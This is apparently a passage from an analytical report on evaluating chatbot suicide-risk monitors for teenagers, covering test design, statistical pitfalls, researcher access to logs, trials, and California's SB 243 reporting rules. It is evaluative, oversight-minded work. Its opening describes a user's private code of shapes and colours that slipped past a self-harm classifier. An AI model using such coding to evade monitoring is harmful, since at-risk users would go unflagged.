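The Ash audit suggests another pair of test conversations. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the message. Sending the same coded message after a history that explains the code, and after one that doesn't, would test whether a monitor can use earlier messages to interpret a later one.

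A paired test could also settle the argument over ChatGPT's parent alerts. Testers would send the same explicit disclosure from accounts matched on age, price tier and linking time. Half the accounts would have a history of homework questions, and half would have weeks of worrying remarks. If ChatGPT alerted parents 20% of the time in one group and 80% in the other, about a dozen accounts per group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Distinguishing 60% from 80% would take more than 80 per group. Outsiders would need weeks to build the histories, but OpenAI could presumably load dated messages into a test copy of its system in an afternoon.

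### The missing outcomes

These tests all check whether a monitor finds disclosures and responds as its designers intended. It is much harder to test whether it finds the teenagers who will go on to attempt suicide, because a service rarely learns which users did. A user who stops writing may be in hospital or may just have got bored of the app.

Complete records wouldn't solve the problem, because a good response to an alert can prevent the attempt that the monitor predicted. Suppose 200 users would attempt suicide in the next three months if nobody stepped in. The monitor flags 1,000 users, including 100 of the 200, so its sensitivity for attempts is 50% and its predictive value is 10%. If responses to the alerts prevent half of the attempts among flagged users, a later count would find 50 attempts in that group and 100 among the rest. Sensitivity would appear to be 33% and predictive value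 5%.

An effective response to an alert can make the monitor look less accurate, because it may prevent the suicide attempt that would have confirmed the alert. Conversely, if an alert set off a violent row at home and the teenager then attempted suicide, the alert would count as a correct prediction even though it may have contributed to the attempt.

One remedy is to match users' accounts to hospital and death records, with their consent. Suicides are too rare to be much use, since there would be about 57 a year among a million US users aged 12 to 17. The same users would report around 29,000 attempts, but most attempts don't lead to a hospital visit. Matching also connects teenagers' private messages to their medical records, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A third party could do the matching and return only totals, which would reduce the privacy risk.

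Giving outside researchers access to logs is more practical. Common Sense Media asks OpenAI to provide data for independent evaluators and to share the results of its internal safety tests. Outside clinicians could read a random sample, including unflagged conversations, and measure sensitivity per user without knowing any outcomes. But strangers would then be reading messages from teenagers who may have chosen a chatbot for its privacy. Removing names offers limited protection, because a detailed account of someone's life can still identify them.

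Trials of alert thresholds can test whether the response helps, which is the most important question. Nobody knows whether a review within one day is better for someone like Callum than a review within seven, so a service could randomly assign users like him to one or the other. It couldn't ethically do this with Ruth. Comparing the total number of attempts in each group also avoids the problem of prevented attempts, because prevention lowers the total.

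If 10% of these users would attempt suicide within a year and faster review cut that to 8%, such a trial would need about 3,200 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would have to ask users whether they had attempted suicide, and if they lost touch with 30%, as Brent's team did, they would need to start with nearly 4,600 in each group. Only a big chatbot company could recruit that many.

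Access to logs is the best place to start because it needs no follow-up and could produce results within months. But without a trial, a service may never know whether its alerts do more good than harm.

### What the law makes services report

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report each year, from 1 July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have, according to a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Operators must also have a protocol that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services, and must publish its details on their websites. They must remind minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

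*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (AGORA, 2025) requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and requires the office to post data from the reports online.

The number of referrals is a weak measure of safety. It rises when more users are in danger, but also when the service grows or the chatbot starts offering helplines to people who don't need them. It can also fall because the chatbot offers helplines less often, even if users are in just as much danger. In Common Sense Media's test, the share of replies naming a crisis hotline dropped from 33% to 23% on the same 201 prompts after ChatGPT's teen version launched. A report to the state would have shown 30% fewer referrals, which a reader might have taken to mean that teenagers were doing better.

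Legislators considered stronger requirements. A California Legislature analysis of one draft lists three that are not in the final law: a count of how often the operator detected suicidal ideation, a count of how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and regular audits by an independent third party. Losing the audits matters more than losing the count of detections, which would have had some of the same faults as a count of referrals. An auditor could have looked for users the monitor missed.

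"Evidence-based" is also hard to define. The evidence for the ASQ and the Columbia scale comes from people answering questions, not from software reading chats. *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that several states now use this wording, and that California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington let private individuals sue. None of the laws it covers sets a threshold for ending a conversation. The threat of lawsuits could push companies to test their monitors properly, but it could also discourage them from looking for teenagers their monitors missed, since a written record of those cases could be used against them in court.

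Oregon may learn more than California about whether its safeguards work. Lines for Life, in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*, welcomes a requirement that would allow the state to measure their effect over time. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further package of child-safety laws in September 2026, which includes limits on chatbot sessions. Shorter sessions might help a teenager like Tom, but they are not evidence that a monitor works.

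SB 243 also limits the annual report to the items it lists. A company that wanted to give the state its monitor's sensitivity per user, or the share of alerts that proved right, would have to publish those figures elsewhere.
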